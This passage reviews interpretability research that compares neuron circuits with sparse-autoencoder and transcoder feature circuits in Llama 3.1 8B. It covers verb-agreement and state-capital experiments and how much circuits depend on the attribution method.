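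Arora and colleagues tested both points on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. For each kind, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. Using neurons in place of output entries made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than the SAE feature circuits.

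Relevance patching closed the remaining gap. With this method, the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier preserved nearly all of the model's performance, and removing it eliminated nearly all of that performance. The method only slightly improved the circuits from SAEs on MLP outputs and did not improve those from SAEs on the residual stream.

Their version of the method also halves the slope wherever two quantities that depend on the input are multiplied. Otherwise, each quantity would get credit for the whole product, as happened earlier with pairs of features in an attention score. The attributions still depend on linear approximations, so having no reconstruction error doesn't make them exact predictions of what happens when a neuron changes.

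A second experiment repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method found 257 neurons with high attribution scores. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Dallas, one for Texas and one for saying "Austin". Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of a different state.

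Beyond this example, changing one neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the name of the state on most of 50 questions about capitals. But interpreting a circuit of neurons still takes judgement. A person chose the 23 neurons and their groups, and the researchers also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. They acknowledge that fairly complete circuits contain too many neurons for people to interpret easily.

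The results seem to conflict with those of Ameisen and colleagues, who found in 2025 that transcoder features substantially outperformed neurons on every measure they used. But the two comparisons tested different things:

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons included | Those above an activation cutoff | Those with the highest attribution scores |
| Compared with | Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders | SAEs |
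| Main measures | Interpretability, reconstruction, and how much of a graph avoids error terms | How few units preserve the choice of verb |
| Result | Transcoders much better | About equal |

Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below the cutoff to zero because stronger activations are easier to interpret. This probably put neurons at a disadvantage, since a weakly active neuron can still have a large effect. Templeton and colleagues found that activation was a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature, and the same may be true of neurons. Arora and colleagues object that the 2025 comparison did not include the obvious alternative of tracing the graph through all the neurons.

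However, a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. The verb test shows that a few neurons are enough to control the choice, but it doesn't measure whether people can say what each neuron represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as interpretable as a feature's, while its weaker ones are more mixed, which is compatible with both results.

Neurons can also give different explanations for different inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks in five models, keeping the 10% of neurons with the highest scores. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of only 4–5% of each circuit. Removing these shared neurons still damaged performance on their own task far more than removing another task's neurons did.

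The low overlap resembles the "during" result, in which different features were active on different prompts with the same answer. It may also partly reflect the size of the circuits, which contain ten per cent of each model's neurons. That is at least 22,000 neurons, compared with about 200 in the verb experiment, so many of them may have had tiny effects. Li and Subramani report preliminary evidence that circuits made of learned features don't solve the problem either.

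The choice of attribution method also made a large difference. Li and Subramani compared the neuron circuits that relevance patching and a version of integrated gradients found for the same task. Of the neurons in at least one circuit, only 16% were in both.
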